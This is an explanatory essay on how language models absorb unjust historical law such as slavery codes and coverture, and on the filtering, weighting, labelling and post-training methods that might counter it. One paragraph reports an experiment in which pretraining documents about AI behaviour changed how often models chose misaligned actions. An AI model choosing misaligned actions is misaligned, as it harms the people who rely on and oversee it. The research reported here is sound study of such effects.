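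Some of this could come from the subject matter of the cases. A criminal appeal puts the defendant's name near words like "assault" whatever the judge thinks of him, and American courts convict Black people at disproportionate rates. The economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Arianna Ornaghi came closer to judges' own attitudes by estimating how strongly each federal appeals judge's written opinions linked men with careers and women with families. Judges whose opinions showed a stronger link voted more conservatively in cases about gender, assigned fewer opinions to female colleagues and cited female judges less. Appeals courts assign judges to cases more or less at random, so differences in their cases probably don't explain the differences in voting.

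Language models are far more complicated than word embeddings, but they can form similar associations. In 2025 Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues gave word-association tests to eight models that developers had already trained not to express prejudice. The models still produced common stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They had learned from many kinds of text, so the result doesn't show how much of the stereotyping came from legal text.

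There is little evidence about language models and legal text in particular. In *Questioning Biases in Case Judgment Summaries*, Deroy and Maity (2023) counted words in summaries that now-old AI models produced from Indian and British judgments. One set of ChatGPT summaries of the British judgments had 6.3% as many female words as the originals and 5.2% as many male words, while expert summaries had 9.1% as many of both. Relative to the originals, the models used slightly more female words than male words, but a word count can't show how a summary describes women. Deroy and Maity found no strong evidence of racial bias, though the Indian judgments contained only ten of the race-related words on their lists.

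### Models trained only on old text

Training a model only on old text shows more directly what it learns from that text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) did this in *Introducing talkie*, using 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1931, including case law. They warn that the resulting model, talkie, reflects the culture and values of those texts and that its output can offend people.

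In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5, a modern model, and then predict whether that model would judge morally contested situations good, bad or neither. Compared with the GPT-5.5 group, the talkie group became less inclined to think people in the past were more moral. But the two models also differ in size and training method, so the date of their training text may not explain all of the effect.

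Yakura and colleagues state that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people of the time believed. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, gives two reasons: the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour, and compressing many documents into one model may blur the differences between their writers. A model trained on Maryland's law reports would learn a good deal about how John Townshend's brother and nephew argued, but very little from the people whose freedom they were contesting.

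A Polish project shows how much a model's output can depend on the prompt. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on text from before 1918. Given a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", a small model continued with the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger one wrote in the style of a population study, with made-up figures. But given the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model produced a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. These are single samples, and the hostile one came from a prompt that named the topic. The researchers chose not to suppress such output, because historians want a model that reproduces the period as it was.

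It is hard to keep later text out of a collection limited by date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913, yet it could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the leak to library records that dated a journal by the year the series began, which let later volumes through the filter. Similarly, an early version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his legislation.

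Such leaks seem rare. Even by a lenient standard, the versions of the 1913 model that Luo and colleagues trained to follow instructions could describe no more than 0.6% of later events. But by the same standard they could describe only about 20% of the earlier events they should have learned about, so the test probably misses some leaks. Luo and colleagues add that later social values could also have leaked in, and would be harder to detect than facts. A filter for old law would have the same trouble with a modern edition of Blackstone, because the editor may use footnotes to condemn laws that Blackstone defends.

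Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested the easier approach of asking a modern model to imitate the past. They found that including examples of period prose in a prompt did not produce output consistent with period style. Further training on old text produced imitations that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell them from real period prose.

### Removing documents

Henderson and colleagues built Pile of Law, a large collection of legal text, partly to improve how developers filter training data. In 2022 they found that this filtering was inconsistent. Some developers deleted pages containing words from a list, others dropped whole sources that seemed offensive, and GPT-3's developers had not filtered for toxic content at all. Courts have long experience deciding what to keep out of public documents, so Henderson and colleagues suggested that AI developers start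 from courts' rules.

Some of these rules are simple. Courts in nearly every country they examined protect the identities of children, and none normally publishes dates of birth or bank account numbers. Other rules depend on context. American immigration appeals sometimes replace an applicant's name with initials, and Henderson and colleagues trained a small model to predict when. It scored about 80% on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Adding a sentence about asylum or torture to a person's biography made the model more likely to recommend initials, which is consistent with federal privacy rules. So a model can learn at least one contextual filter from past legal decisions. But a filter for unjust law could not learn from slave-state judges in the same way, because it has to assess those judges' decisions.

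Professional rules forbid judges and lawyers from using racist slurs but allow them to quote slurs as evidence. A word list can't distinguish between these uses. Henderson and colleagues also pointed out that many models of the time could process only 512 tokens at once. A long quotation could fill that space, and the model would learn from it as if the judge had written it. Newer models can process much longer passages, so this is less of a problem now.

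They then ran four automatic toxicity filters on sentences from Supreme Court opinions. A score of 1 indicates complete confidence that a sentence is toxic.

| Case | What the sentence does | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969) | States that a majority does not need anti-discrimination rules to protect it | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
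| *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) | Quotes a ban on interracial marriage that the Court struck down | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) | Denies that the descendants of enslaved Africans are citizens | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

All four filters rated the *Loving* sentence more toxic than the *Dred Scott* sentence. With a cut-off just above 0.5, every filter would delete the *Loving* sentence, and three of the four would keep the one from *Dred Scott*. Henderson and colleagues also found a large rise in flagged sentences in civil rights cases between 1950 and 1970, when courts were striking down segregation and often had to quote the laws they were rejecting.

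When Henderson and colleagues added two sentences of context before and after each of 5,000 sentences that Toxigen had flagged, the average toxicity score fell by about 56 percentage points. Some of the flagged sentences were harmless quotations, but others were plainly toxic and scored lower only because the added text diluted them.

They left the collection largely unfiltered because they considered cases such as *Brown* and *Loving* crucial for legal models to understand, "despite (or perhaps because of)" what the opinions say about unjust laws. They also wanted other researchers to have the full text so they could develop better filters. They acknowledged that some opinions rely on precedents from discriminatory legal regimes.

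A current language model could read the whole of *Loving* and recognise that the Court struck the ban down, so the mistakes in the table are probably avoidable now. The larger problem is that unjust rules can be written in polite language. The Virginia act of 1662 contains no insult, and *Townshend* discusses the validity of a will in sober legal prose. A developer would therefore need a filter that identifies unjust rules rather than toxic language.

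Even a perfect filter would have drawbacks. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The filtered models still lacked this knowledge after extensive further training on it, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could use the dangerous information when it appeared in a prompt. Filtering may be good enough for weapons, where the aim is to keep the model from having the knowledge. But a legal assistant trained without text about coverture would still find old opinions on it when searching a database, and would have less information about why lawyers stopped following them.

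Another 2025 experiment suggests that some bad material can be useful. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on ordinary web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. More 4chan text made the models more toxic at first, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove without damaging other abilities, because toxicity had become more distinct from other concepts inside the model. A model that had read many slave cases might likewise be easier to correct than one that had read a few. But toxicity is usually easier to recognise than injustice in a property dispute, so the result may not carry over.

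### Giving old law less weight

Weighting keeps every document but lets some count for less. In pretraining, a model adjusts its parameters to make the documents it sees more probable. With weights, it minimises

loss = −Σ wᵢ log p(dᵢ),

where p(dᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to document i, and wᵢ is the weight of that document. Showing the model a document a tenth as often has much the same effect as giving it a weight of 0.1.

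Imagine 100 court opinions about whether a husband owns his wife's wages. Ninety older opinions uphold coverture. The other ten, which courts issued after women could vote, reject it. If each older opinion has weight *w* and each later one has weight 1, the share of the total weight that supports coverture is

90w / (90w + 10).

If a prompt gives no hint of the date, a model that fits the data perfectly would predict the coverture answer with this same probability. The probability is 90% with equal weights, 64% at a weight of 0.2, and 47% at 0.1. The two answers are equally likely when *w* is one ninth, or about 0.11. A developer's choice between 0.2 and 0.1 therefore changes which answer the model predicts more often. She can't learn the right weight from the opinions, so she has to get it from a standard such as inclusion.

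She could reduce the arbitrariness by counting independent judgements instead of documents. Suppose that five of the courts behind the ninety older opinions considered the question afresh and the rest followed precedent. If all ten later opinions were independent, coverture would have the support of 5 of 15 judgements, or 33%. But later courts follow precedent too, and if the ten opinions rest on only two independent judgements, coverture has 5 of 7, or 71%. Correcting for copying only among the older opinions would therefore bias the count toward the answer she wanted. Even after correcting both sides, she would have to decide how much to trust five judges who ruled when wives could not vote.

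Weighting by date is the easiest version to carry out, since most legal documents are dated. It would discount eighteenth-century slave codes, but also the 1777 petition in which Prince Hall and others asked Massachusetts to end slavery. It would also give nearly full weight to the Indian Supreme Court's 2013 judgment restoring section 377. Weighting by source has similar problems. A rule favouring the highest courts would favour *Dred Scott*, and one favouring elected legislatures would favour many of the slave codes.

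A model also learns less about the old law when those opinions have low weights. At a weight of 0.1, each opinion has roughly a tenth of its normal effect on training, so the model may learn the general idea of coverture but confuse the details.

Developers can't count on later training to cancel out these choices. In January 2026 Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues reported an experiment on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They added many invented documents in which AI systems behaved well to the pretraining data, and the rate at which the models chose misaligned actions fell from 45% to 9%. Documents about badly behaved AI had the opposite effect. Post-training reduced both effects but did not eliminate them. The documents were about AI, not marriage or property, but the experiment suggests that the balance of views in pretraining can affect the finished model.

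The coverture example also assumes a prompt with no date. If a prompt begins like an English opinion from 1850, a well-trained model should continue with the law of 1850, however the documents were weighted in training. Models can learn different patterns for different contexts, and labeling is meant to take advantage of this.

### Labels and later criticism

A label describes the kind of document the model is about to read. The label for *Townshend* might give the court and the year, and state that the case decided whether enslaved people would go free and that nobody enslaved could vote or sit on a jury. The model then learns the probability of a text given its label. In the coverture example, it would learn that opinions labelled "before women could vote" uphold the doctrine and that opinions labelled "after women could vote" reject it. It can learn both patterns fully, so the developer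 doesn't have to choose between 0.1 and 0.2. But she still has to choose which label the finished system should use when it answers a question, which is the same moral decision made later.

The idea has worked reasonably well for other kinds of text. In 2023 Tomasz Korbak and colleagues marked passages as good or bad during pretraining, then prompted the models for good text. This cut undesirable output by up to a factor of ten. In 2025 Tianyu Gao and colleagues put web addresses in front of training documents and left them out during a final stage so the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way did as well as an ordinary one with a third less data. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address also made harmful output less common.

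*Safety Pretraining*, a 2025 study by Pratyush Maini, Sachin Goyal and colleagues, combined labels with several other measures. They filtered web pages with a safety classifier, rewrote unsafe pages to add context, added examples of refusals and moral explanations, and marked harmful passages with a special label. When the model generated text, they steered it away from continuations it associated with the label. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from about 39% to about 8%, with no loss on general tasks. This drop reflects all the measures together, so it does not show what labels would achieve alone.

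Old law is harder to label than harmful web pages. Models have had trouble recognising overruled cases, and even a label that correctly called *Townshend* good law would not flag the injustice in the case. A single label can also be too crude for a mixed document such as South Carolina's act of 1740, so a developer would probably want to label sections separately. She could start by labelling facts such as the date, the parties and who could vote, since people can check these without agreeing on a moral theory.

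Pairing goes further by putting criticism close enough to the document for the model to read both at once. *Greenwood v. Curtis* could appear with Judge Sedgwick's dissent marked as a dissent, and Blackstone's chapter on marriage with the 1848 declaration from Seneca Falls. Criticism from the period is especially useful because it shows that people disagreed at the time. If all the criticism were modern, a model might learn that everyone once accepted coverture and later changed their minds.

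The criticism has to fit the document, and most of the 12,000 or so known slave cases have probably never received any. A developer could have a language model write it, much as Maini, Goyal and colleagues had one rewrite web pages, but that model's values would then enter the training data thousands of times. Automatic criticism may also become formulaic. If every slave case ended with the same paragraph of disapproval, a model trained on them could learn to add the paragraph without learning what was wrong. It might even add it to *Arabas v. Ivers*, in which the court freed the enslaved man.

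### Correcting the model afterwards

The cheapest option is to leave pretraining alone and correct for unjust law in post-training. The model keeps what it has learned about old law, and the developer can change the correction later without repeating pretraining.

Post-training can easily bring in modern habits, as Levine and colleagues found with their model talkie. To keep those habits out, they began with old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers to make it better at following instructions. Talkie's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but an earlier, smaller version had come out of this stage answering in lists, like a modern chatbot. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues built every training answer for their 1913 model from the words of a historical source, adding only a few common function words. A modern judge's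 influence would help a developer who wants modern values. But the change in the model's values may be shallower than it looks, even if a change in its style is easy to see.

In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed language models short texts in African American English and in standardised American English, without mentioning anyone's race. The models more often suggested less prestigious jobs for the speakers of African American English, and more often sentenced them to death in hypothetical murder trials. Yet when asked directly about Black people, models trained on human feedback gave fairly positive descriptions. The training had improved what the models said about race without removing the prejudice from their decisions. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a developer who only asked a model whether slavery was wrong could miss similar prejudice in its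 decisions.

Further training can also bring old material back. In December 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a modern model to give outdated nineteenth-century names for birds. The model then began to answer questions on other subjects as if it were living in that century, though nobody had trained it to, and in one answer it described the electrical telegraph as a recent invention. A law firm that trained a model further on old land cases could conceivably bring back some old attitudes too, although the experiment doesn't show how likely this is.

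Post-training is probably still necessary whatever a developer does earlier, because a system can't learn from labels and weights how to answer an ordinary question. But if the pretraining data presents coverture mainly as settled law, post-training has more to correct.

### Learning the direction of moral change

All these methods apply a standard the developer already has. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tries to learn from history how values change, so that an AI system need not keep the values of its own time. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues worry that AI systems trained on present opinion will reinforce it in their users and so make moral progress harder.

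Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022. For each of nine centuries, they further trained a small and a large version of the modern model Llama 3 on that century's text. The eighteen models serve as stand-ins for people of the past. The researchers put 5,104 questions to a model and summarised its answers as scores on nineteen dimensions, such as how it chooses between moral rules that conflict.

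An AI system then moves through the centuries, learning from each stand-in in turn, and faces three tasks. In the simplest, it scores well if its values match those of the current century. In the prediction task, it scores well if it is close to the values of later centuries. The last task adds feedback by training the stand-in on the system's answers, and the score depends on whether the stand-in still moves towards the values that history actually produced.

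Qiu and colleagues compared systems that only update on each century's preferences with systems that extrapolate the trend. Suppose 20% of people in one century accept that a wife may own property, then 40% in the next and 60% in the one after. A system that only updates learns 60%, while one that extrapolates in a straight line trains towards 80%.

Extrapolation did not clearly outperform updating alone. On the prediction task, where extrapolation should have had an advantage, the highest score, 31.7, came from a system that only updated, while the best extrapolating system scored 31.3. With a different training method, extrapolation scored higher, 29.5 to 23.3. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as exploratory and far from conclusive.

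The stand-ins are a weak point. Llama 3 had been trained on a great deal of modern text before it was trained on seventeenth-century text, and Qiu and colleagues report that their stand-ins have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Models like talkie avoid most of this problem, but training them requires far more text than survives from the thirteenth century.

Another difficulty is that ProgressGym's sources change between centuries. Pile of Law supplies about 69% of its text, estimated from the published document counts and average lengths. Most of that is American legal writing, so it can't cover the early centuries, which rely much more on books. A change in the measured values between centuries could partly reflect the shift from sermons to court opinions. A century is also long enough for the law to reverse itself, so the nineteenth-century stand-ins are trained on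 both slave codes and the laws that abolished slavery, and on both coverture and the acts that dismantled it.

ProgressGym's measure of progress poses the most serious problem for filtering unjust law. Qiu and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming which direction of change is better, so they give more credit for matching later values. This counts the end of slavery as progress because it lasted. But if the laws that stopped Black Southerners from voting had also lasted, a system would have earned credit for predicting them. ProgressGym can help test whether a system keeps up with change, but the developer still needs a reason to think a particular change was an improvement.

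Later work has studied the worry behind the project more than it has improved the method. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and other colleagues simulated a loop in which models learn beliefs from people and pass them back. In records of real conversations with GPT models, they also found that the release of new versions was followed by sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of what people wrote about. Such a loop would produce these drops, but so could changes in who was using the models and for what.

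### Knowing about a law and endorsing it

A good legal assistant should accurately describe coverture, the doctrine under which an English husband owned his wife's earnings in 1850, without applying it when advising a couple today. Historical accuracy and current advice need separate tests, because a model can pass one and fail the other. A model trained on legal records that omit coverture might give couples excellent advice but incorrectly state that the doctrine never existed.

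A developer can test a model's knowledge of past law fairly simply, by asking questions about specific dates and checking the answers against legal history. For example, she can ask who owned a wife's earnings in England in 1850 and in 1871, or whether an English court in 1992 could convict a husband of raping his wife. She should also ask about some invented rules, to catch a model that agrees that any harsh-sounding law once existed.

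To test endorsement, she should avoid naming the old doctrine, because post-training has probably taught the model what to say about it. She could instead describe a couple in which one person earns all the money, ask who should decide how to spend it, then swap the sexes and ask again. Suppose that over many such pairs the model picks the earner 60% of the time when the earner is the husband and 45% when it is the wife. The gap is evidence that the model treats husbands and wives differently, even if it condemns coverture whenever anyone mentions it. For slavery, she could ask about an unfamiliar arrangement with a similar structure, such as a debt contract that binds a worker's children.

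The Polish models show why the prompt matters in such tests. A historian who asks for a newspaper column from 1900 wants it to include the prejudices of 1900, so a hostile reply shows that the model can reproduce the writing of the period. The same text after a neutral opening would be a much worse sign.

A developer could train several small models that differ only in how their training data handles old law, then test each model's knowledge and endorsement of that law. Removal would probably reduce both. Labels are more likely to reduce endorsement without reducing knowledge, but this is a guess until someone runs the experiment on legal text.

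Neither test checks whose values a model takes the law to represent. *Chronologic* describes the risk that casual users will ask a model "what Victorians thought about" some social problem and get a misleading answer. A developer could test for this by asking what people in South Carolina thought of slavery in 1740. A model might recite the slave act accurately, call it an atrocity, and still answer that people there accepted slavery, even though most of them were enslaved.
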